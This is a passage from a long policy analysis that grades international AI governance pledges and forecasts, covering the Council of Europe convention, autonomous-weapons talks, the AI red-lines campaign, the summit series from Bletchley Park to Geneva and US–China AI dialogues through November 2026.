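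Membership also made a difference. In Geneva, Russia and the United States both had a veto. The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, less than three weeks before the negotiating committee first met. China did not take part in the negotiations, and the United States took part but, as a non-member, had no vote on the final text.

Negotiators in Strasbourg and Geneva both made concessions to reluctant governments. Those in Strasbourg kept the treaty binding but narrowed its content, giving governments a choice of rules for companies and exempting national security, so that the United States could sign it. In Geneva, supporters of a treaty gave up both the binding form and the prohibitions, and were left with a mandate to continue drafting.

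The consensus rule does not fully explain why the Geneva forum has made so little new weapons law, though many campaigners blame it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian reported that the forum had made no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is roughly right if one leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. But in 1995 the forum, under the same rule, banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The United States had renounced such lasers a few weeks earlier.

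Countries can still agree by consensus to ban a weapon that the major powers can do without. Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban because armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the governments that oppose binding rules are major arms producers. The Council of Europe did not face this problem because its convention excludes defence. If its negotiators had tried to regulate military AI, they might well have failed despite the easier voting rule.

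There are only two cases, and they differ in voting rule, membership and subject, so it isn't possible to tell how much each factor contributed. Other weapons treaties offer some evidence. After the Geneva forum produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 countries signed a ban 14 months later. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions in 2007 and had an agreed text after about 15 months. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both treaties. It seems that the voting rule determines whether states agree on a text, while the major military powers decide whether to accept it based on the subject.

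Some campaigners now want to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons the way states pursued the one on landmines. If a government issued an invitation in January 2027 and others moved as fast as they did then, states could sign a treaty by about March 2028. That would meet Guterres's call on a lenient reading, since he did not say which countries had to join, but it would disappoint anyone who expected the treaty to restrain the largest armies.

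### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

The most ambitious of the three efforts also had the shortest deadline. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). A red line here prohibits a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

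More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. Former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia also signed. All the heads of state and ministers who signed had left office, so the signatories could not deliver what they asked for.

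The campaign did not endorse a particular list of red lines and left that to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include:

- leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI
- using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring
- deploying AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction
- developing AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation

The campaign's website gives two standards for success. In the call, the organisers demand an agreement that is operational and enforceable by the end of 2026. Under the next steps, they suggest only the start of a treaty process by that date. The General Assembly could consider a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or willing states could launch treaty negotiations with a joint ministerial statement. The strict reading should use the call, and the lenient one can use the next steps, which are probably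 closer to what the organisers thought attainable.

Fifteen months was unlikely to be enough for the full demand. The Council of Europe spent more than two years preparing and another two negotiating a treaty that provides for no inspectors. Diplomats spent over a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which then took another four years to enter into force. The campaign cites that convention as a model because it has a verification body. One of the campaign's examples was a ban on killing by autonomous weapons without human control, which governments had already been discussing in Geneva for more than a decade.

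Technical problems stood in the way too. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the campaign, acknowledges two. First, a red line has to be precise enough to test. That may be possible for self-replication, since an AI system copying itself is an identifiable act. It is much harder for "power-seeking", because a system that gathers more information or computing power may just be doing its job. Second, developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross the line, and the article concedes that they probably can't do so with today's language models.

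It answers that regulators should still demand the proof, as they do with nuclear power stations, and that developers who can't supply it should build different systems. That position is coherent on safety, but it makes a quick agreement less likely, because a government that accepted it might have to keep its own companies' best models off the market.

The campaigners also overstated how much was already in place. They described the Council of Europe's convention as setting binding rules for its signatories, although signing a treaty does not bind a state to follow it. The article on the OECD's site says the convention includes a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights, but the convention only requires parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or a ban.

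The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and reported contact with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six risks came up every time, among them loss of control, cyberattacks and the safety of children. The organisers saw this as potential convergence, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them, and agreeing that a risk is serious is much easier than agreeing on the exact point at which to prohibit something.

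The organisers had hoped that the July 2026 session of the UN's new Global Dialogue would produce a document with clear and verifiable red lines, but it produced only the co-chairs' summary of differing views. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still pressing for common limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

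Governments came closest on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

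This resembles the joint statement that the organisers had suggested, but falls short of it because it did not launch negotiations and left the thresholds for later. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign. Neither did France, although the campaign had pointed to its 2026 presidency of the G7 as one of its opportunities. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

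Two days later, the campaign's organisers (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect) urged governments in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. This narrower demand is close to one of the examples in their original call, and it may be easier to negotiate than a full set of prohibitions.

### Grading the dated statements

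| Statement | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators will finish the AI convention by November 2023 (Council of Europe) | Pledge | Not met: six months late | Met |
| Ratifications should follow quickly (Pejčinović Burić, 2024) | Call | Not met: one in 27 months | Partly met: the EU has ratified |
| States should ban offensive autonomous weapons (open letter, 2015) | Call | Not met | Not met |
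| Treaty negotiations on these weapons should open in 2019 (campaigners, 2018) | Call | Not met | Partly met: states agreed in 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument |
| States should conclude a binding instrument on these weapons by 2026 (Guterres, 2023) | Call | Undecided until 31 December; failure all but certain | Not met |
| Governments should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 (2025) | Call | Undecided until 31 December; failure all but certain | Not met so far: 21 countries called for thresholds but launched no negotiations |
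| States will elaborate an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 (review conference, 2026) | Pledge | Undecided | Undecided |

The only date anyone came close to meeting was the one governments set for their own negotiators. Guterres and the campaigners set dates for other people and may have meant them mainly as pressure, so those dates are weak evidence of what they expected.

In late November 2026 Guterres set another deadline, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A framework could be anything from a declaration to a treaty, so a grader should write down now what would count. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives.

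## The AI summit series since Bletchley Park

AI summits have been much easier to arrange than AI treaties because a summit needs no ratification. Governments have held four summits since November 2023, and two more countries have agreed to host the next ones. People who expected the summits to continue were right. Many of them also expected the summits to stay focused on safety and their commitments to become firmer, and they were mostly wrong about that.

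| Summit | Main subject | Who signed the main text | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Adoption, investment and the public interest | 58 countries | United States, Britain |
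| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access | 86 countries at first | No leading AI power |

### Bletchley Park and its dated promises

Two months before the first summit, the UK government set five objectives for it. They included a shared understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI and a process for governments to keep working together on those risks, but no binding rules. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, similarly proposed a declaration on AI safety and a roadmap for the period after the summit.

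In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". New Zealand joined them a year later. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had thought an agreement with China impossible. If he described their view fairly, they expected too little, though the declaration required almost nothing of China.

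A smaller group made a more practical agreement. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies, but not China. Sunak said the group would work together on testing new models before release, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would be ready to assess the next generation before developers deployed it in 2024. The institute tested some models before release that year, including OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but testing was voluntary, so the companies decided what to submit.

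According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France would host the next in-person summit "in a year from now". The Seoul summit opened about three weeks late and the Paris summit about three months late, so both pledges pass only on the lenient reading.

### Seoul and Paris

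The Korean meeting turned out to be more than a mini virtual summit. Leaders met online, but ministers met in person, and 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The companies came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and included China's Zhipu AI. The Chinese government took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. The agenda covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, so it had begun to widen before the Paris summit.

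*The AI Summit Series*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, noted before the Paris summit that there were no public plans for the series beyond February 2025. France organised its summit around five themes: public interest, the future of work, trust and security, global governance, and innovation. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes this as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning adoption of AI.

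The Paris statement disappointed people who wanted more on safety. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* found nothing concrete in it about AI risks and no mention of the safety report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The signatories also did not guarantee another summit in the series.

The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain was therefore partly asking for more substance, which a count of refusals would not show.

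Donald Trump's new administration, which took office three weeks before the summit, probably strengthened a change of subject that was already under way. Kraus points out that France had begun planning the summit well before the American election. In late 2023 France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI, a few months after the French developer Mistral raised €105 million.

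### New Delhi

According to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, many people hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle powers a way to shape AI, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. The summit drew large investment pledges, but no coalition of middle powers emerged. On the sidelines, India itself joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply.

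The declaration came out a day later than expected. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it, and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later put the total at 91. The United States, China, Britain and Russia endorsed it.

The New Delhi declaration was easy to endorse. The version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives such as a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI, and they refer to security and trust where the Bletchley signatories referred to safety.

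Companies promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied. He said delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but only in the corridors.

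Safety was on the programme, though not in the result. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a session with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and OECD head Mathias Cormann, who wanted a common system for reporting AI incidents. The Malaysian minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards would have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

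### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva in June 2027. Its selection shows how informal the series is. The Swiss government first expressed interest in June 2025 and had secured the funding by January 2026. The final decision was left to the summit in New Delhi, according to the government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva meeting and host its own in 2028.

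Swiss plans for the summit's content have become broader. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported that President Guy Parmelin said in February 2026 that Geneva would focus on international law, with an emphasis on commonly accepted global rules. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an August announcement from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, instead gives AI's opportunities and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use as the two priorities. Almost any agenda would fit the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust". A grader should hold the hosts to Parmelin's wording, since only that version is specific enough to show whether they fell short.

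DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that the Geneva summit should set up processes that can sustain cooperation from one summit to the next.

### The Oxford proposals for a standing format

Thirty researchers had made detailed proposals for such processes a week before the Paris summit, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025). They argued that the first two summits had succeeded because no other forum concentrated on the most capable AI systems, the meetings were close enough together for each to follow up on the last, and the presence of national leaders encouraged companies to act. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit, so he was partly assessing his own work.

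Velasco and colleagues worried that the series relied too much on its hosts. Each host had to organise a complex event quickly, and later hosts might know less about AI safety than Britain did. A small permanent staff could keep records, track promises and help each new host. They did not want a large bureaucracy, since leaders were willing to put effort into a summit partly because they were free to shape it. Borrowing staff from the OECD also had a drawback, because China is not a member.

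Their other main idea was to divide each summit in two. A core group of countries with advanced AI would negotiate on its risks, with the leading companies present, while a wider group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The paper included a timetable, so it is unusually easy to grade.

| Proposal | What followed | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name hosts for the next three summits within six months | India, Switzerland and the UAE, all confirmed by February 2026 | Not met: about six months late | Met |
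| Begin to set up a small secretariat within six months | Arrangements remain ad hoc | Not met | Not met |
| Have successive hosts plan together | Switzerland worked with India; the UAE will co-chair Geneva | Partly met | Met |
| Hold a summit every year, with technical meetings in between | Gaps of 12 and 16 months; no regular technical meetings | Not met | Partly met |
| Create a separate track for advanced AI | No such track | Not met | Not met |

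*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July 2026 follow-up by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, confirms most of this. They found that the summits had grown but still had informal structures, agendas set by the host and an "ad hoc secretariat". They again argued for two tracks and a more permanent staff.

Governments adopted the proposals that were easy to carry out. Naming a host early requires nothing of the other governments, whereas a secretariat needs money and a core group has to exclude some countries. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, only core group members could have hosted, and its list of 16 possible members did not include Switzerland.

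The 30 researchers knew that governments might not agree, and described political will as the main obstacle. They also warned that attention to the summits could wane and that the focus could drift. The summits' focus later drifted, although attendance grew.

### The network of AI safety institutes

At Bletchley, governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of advanced AI. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Velasco and colleagues list the members as nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the EU's AI Office.

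In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that its new tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

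The technical work has changed less than the names. Members have run joint exercises to compare how they test models in different languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These comparisons are useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently. But the network sets no rules for developers and cannot require them to hand over a model.

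The Bletchley promise of an "internationally inclusive" research network is met on a lenient reading but only partly met on a strict one, because the network consists of nine countries and the EU and leaves out China. Other groups have started to fill the gap, including an AI safety network that Southeast Asian governments set up in 2025 while Malaysia chaired ASEAN, the regional association.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

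The companies that signed in Seoul agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each framework was to explain how the company would assess severe risks, which levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks within about a week of the opening of the Paris summit, and South Korea's Naver had done so in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI produced only a draft covering future models, which it finished in August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu had published no framework by the publication deadline.

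The three best-known frameworks are harder to score because they predate the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. The companies therefore get no credit for publishing them, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised theirs before the Paris summit. The Paris deadline had a clearer effect on companies such as Meta and Amazon, which had to write new frameworks and finished just in time.

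The promise to hold back dangerous models is nearly impossible to score. Each company sets its own limits, measures its own models and can rewrite its framework. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a released model was below the original limit, and they may never hear about a model that wasn't released.

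Voluntary pledges can be scored when they promise a document by a date, but the score is weak evidence of safety. The New Delhi commitments have the same problem. Anyone can check whether a company has published data on how people use its AI, but checking whether it has "strengthened" its testing would require a record of how it tested before.

In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, promised to monitor past and future summit commitments. Velasco and colleagues wanted a secretariat to do this, among other jobs.

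### Whether the change of theme was a failure

Kraus sees the change of theme as part of a wider retreat from AI safety by liberal democracies. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* is just as critical, describing Paris as a turn to "boosterism" while the risks remained. On this view, leaders gave up their one regular meeting about the most dangerous systems as those systems were becoming more capable. Brakel's remark about the corridors supports this criticism because it suggests delegates still cared about the risks but could not agree to put them in writing.

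Defenders of the wider agenda answer that it brought in people the early summits left out. A member of the Paris steering committee wrote in Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* that it led to a week of side events with thousands of people and hundreds of organisations. Many developing countries have no company building advanced AI, so a meeting about access and jobs has more to offer them than one about the risks of a few models.

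The signatures seem to support this reply. The Indian embassy's list of 89 endorsers includes 27 of the 29 original Bletchley signatories, all but Nigeria and Turkey. The other 62 endorsers were not among the original signatories.

But Britain had invited only 28 participants to Bletchley, so the declaration there could not have attracted 89 signatures, whatever its subject. The United States and Britain also signed the narrow Bletchley text but not the broader one in Paris. Both signed in New Delhi, where the declaration was full of voluntary measures, which suggests that weak wording did at least as much as breadth to attract signatures.

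The defenders are right about participation, but they have not shown that wider participation helped with safety. The two-track format could have served both aims, since a summit can hold talks on jobs among 90 countries and separate talks on dangerous models among 16.

### Grading continuity, subject and commitments

| Expectation | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuity** | | | |
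| Governments will meet again in 2024 (Bletchley Declaration, 2023) | Pledge | Met | Met |
| South Korea will co-host within six months, and France will host after a year (2023) | Pledge | Not met: both late | Met |
| **Subject** | | | |
| Bletchley will be the first of a series of "international safety summits" (Sunak, 2023) | Pledge | Not met | Partly met: the series continues, with safety as a minor topic |
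| The mood has shifted "and will shift again" (Wildeford, 2025) | Forecast | Undecided: no date | Arguably met |
| **Commitments** | | | |
| Britain's institute will assess the next generation of models before deployment in 2024 (Sunak, 2023) | Pledge | Partly met: some models | Met |
| Companies will publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit (2024) | Pledge | Partly met | Partly met: most did |
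| Companies will hold back models that exceed their risk limits (2024) | Pledge | Unknown | Unknown |

Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster, made the forecast about the mood in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* but gave no date for it. The best evidence for the forecast so far is the call for mandatory testing of advanced models that 21 countries made outside the summits in September 2026.

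The expectation that the summits would continue scores best because each summit needs only one willing host, and hosting brings prestige and, in India's case, investment. Sunak could not make the same kind of promise about what later summits would discuss, because each host chooses its own agenda. Britain could not decide what France discussed, just as Switzerland will not decide what the Emirates discuss in 2028.

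## Government talks between the United States and China

Talks between the United States and China need both governments to want them, whereas a summit series can continue as long as one government will host the next meeting. An official US commission recommended a regular dialogue in 2021. The two governments held one meeting on AI in May 2024 and then let the talks lapse. They agreed on a new dialogue in 2026, under an American president who says he rejects global regulation of AI.

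### The commission's recommendation in 2021

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman. Its final report, published in March 2021, was mostly about how to stay ahead of China. But the commissioners also recommended a regular, high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies, in which the two governments would look for joint work on problems such as climate change and raise complaints about each other's use of technology. Separately, the commissioners wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia.

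Both recommendations are calls. The words "regular" and "high-level" give a grader something to check, but the commissioners set no date.

The report came out at a poor time. Less than three weeks later, senior American and Chinese diplomats traded accusations in front of television cameras in Anchorage. In August 2022, China cut off several existing channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. That October, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that there would be no regular dialogue on AI soon was mostly describing the state of the relationship at the time.

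### The pledge that newspapers expected in 2023

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Four days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two leaders were set to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Other outlets repeated the story.

The presidents made no such pledge, but the White House said they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. China also mentioned a government dialogue on AI in its account. Neither side gave a date for it.

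The newspaper's forecast is unusually easy to grade because it named the people, the occasion and the content of the pledge. It fails under the strict reading. Its sources may have accurately described what some officials were negotiating, but negotiators often drop clauses from a draft before leaders meet, and a forecaster has to allow for that. A promise of further talks would have been a better forecast for the summit, since that is a common result when two governments can't agree on anything firmer.

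### Geneva, Lima and the freeze

Officials met as promised six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as the first formal meeting between the two governments on AI. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive, and the Chinese called it in-depth, professional and constructive. They issued no joint statement and announced no project.

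The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China.

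Both sides said they were interested in continuing. When Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing that August, China said in its account of his meetings that a second round of talks would be held at a suitable time, but none took place under Biden.

The most substantial result of these years came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Geopolitechs notes that the two countries' leaders had never confirmed this before.

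On a lenient reading, the Lima statement partly fulfills the 2023 press forecast, because half of the expected pledge arrived a year late and in a weaker form. The statement covers only the decision to launch, so a country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. It does not cover drones or provide a way to verify compliance. The statement also partly meets the commission's 2021 call, although Russia has not joined it.

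It is harder to say whether the Geneva meeting helped produce the statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, says it did, while Singer calls the Geneva talks a failure. Officials may have needed the meeting to learn what wording both presidents could accept. But they could also have drafted one sentence about nuclear weapons through ordinary diplomatic contacts, and newspapers had reported on a similar pledge well before the meeting.

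Donald Trump had won the American election eleven days before the Lima meeting, so any follow-up fell to an administration that had not negotiated the statement. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Trump to restart a broader dialogue on AI safety, but this did not happen in 2025. American officials were lukewarm, and negotiations concentrated on chips and computing power. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation, but no talks followed.

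### What analysts expected of the Beijing summit

By the time Trump travelled to Beijing on 13 May 2026, AI had become harder to leave off the agenda. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other recent models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer, writing on the day Trump arrived, expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon and thought 2026 was "a much better time than 2024" for talks. China had also begun to invest more in safety. For example, the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks.

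Singer considered a grand bargain between the United States and China neither realistic nor desirable, and thought the United States should refuse any deal that traded chips for promises on safety. He wanted narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks. Even in those talks, he thought each side should withhold some information, such as the methods it uses to get models to reveal sensitive data.

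Chinese analysts were similarly cautious. *China-US launch AI dialogue* collects several views from the week of the summit:

- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, common terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.
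- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the Lima statement and work out more detailed rules for AI in nuclear command systems. He thought a total ban there was unrealistic.
- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to share methods and incident reports, but said that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone. She also opposed a closed club of a few technological powers.

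These are mostly calls for action rather than predictions, but their concessions show what their authors thought was attainable. None was for a treaty. Xiao's most practical proposal, a channel for incidents, was the one the governments agreed on four months later.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, but their governments reported the result differently. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier, but Geopolitechs noted after Guo's announcement that the US government had still not formally announced any dialogue.

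The American side confirmed the talks in interviews instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. A grader in late May could have recorded that both sides expected talks, but not that they had agreed on their purpose.

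Opinions on the agreement's value were mixed. Fudan University's centre on AI governance thought the summit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

Bessent also said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, a period that ended in about mid-July. Asia Times, citing a Reuters report of 21 July, still described the dialogue as planned. It took place in September, roughly 18 weeks after the summit. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led economic talks in New York on 20 September, where officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides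 had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Moving AI into the trade talks could make the dialogue last longer than the one in 2024. The September session was the eighth round of those consultations, so officials already had a reason to keep meeting. But a breakdown over tariffs could now end the AI talks too. It is also harder to keep safety apart from chips when the same officials negotiate about both, and Singer had warned against trading one for the other.

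Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time both governments put the result in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". A White House fact sheet contains the same two items. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what they would tell each other.

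The texts also use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

Xi had urged Trump to accept safeguards that would keep AI under human control, and Trump had resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the summit with launching the AI dialogue but says it left the wider technology competition unresolved. Jeffrey Prescott wrote in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment that people may remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" at which both governments and the industry preferred ceremony to action.

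### The November meetings in Shenzhen

Expectations for November were more specific. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been short in September and that the November session would take up concrete problems. The account suggested that officials define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what would follow if one side failed to report. It also wanted more countries to have a voice.

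In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain at least two different rules. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, which would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. He then said no major military operation should start without a human being involved. An army could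 follow this second rule by having one general approve an attack in which thousands of drones choose their own targets.

Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should always keep AI under human control. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

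The presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a short text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its fourth point repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text does not mention AI. One more sentence there could have made the extension to Russia that the commission proposed in 2021 and Sun Chenghao proposed in May. The leaders may never have discussed the extension, so its absence does not prove that anyone refused it.

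It is also unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described it in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a session since. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or let the date pass, so the right entry is "unknown" until either government says more. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

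### What both governments have put in writing

| Claim | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The governments will hold talks on AI | November 2023 | Both written accounts |
| Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both written accounts |
| The governments will open an AI dialogue | May 2026 | China's announcement; American officials confirmed talks only in interviews |
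| The talks should keep powerful models from non-state actors | May 2026 | Bessent's interviews only |
| There will be a dialogue and an incident channel | September 2026 | Both written lists |
| Both sides will say "super intelligence" | September 2026 | The White House's list only |
| AI should always stay under human control | November 2026 | China's written account |
| Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | November 2026 | Bessent's interview only |

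The American and Chinese accounts of the talks both include promises of meetings and a means of communication, and a single principle about nuclear weapons. The broader claims, about terrorists' access to models or human involvement in warfare, come from one official, Bessent, describing the talks to an American audience. His description may be accurate, but the United States would have no agreed text to cite if China's army used an autonomous weapon.

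Even the items in both lists are not treaties. Each government published its own document, and neither president signed a common one on AI.

### The survey on a binding deal

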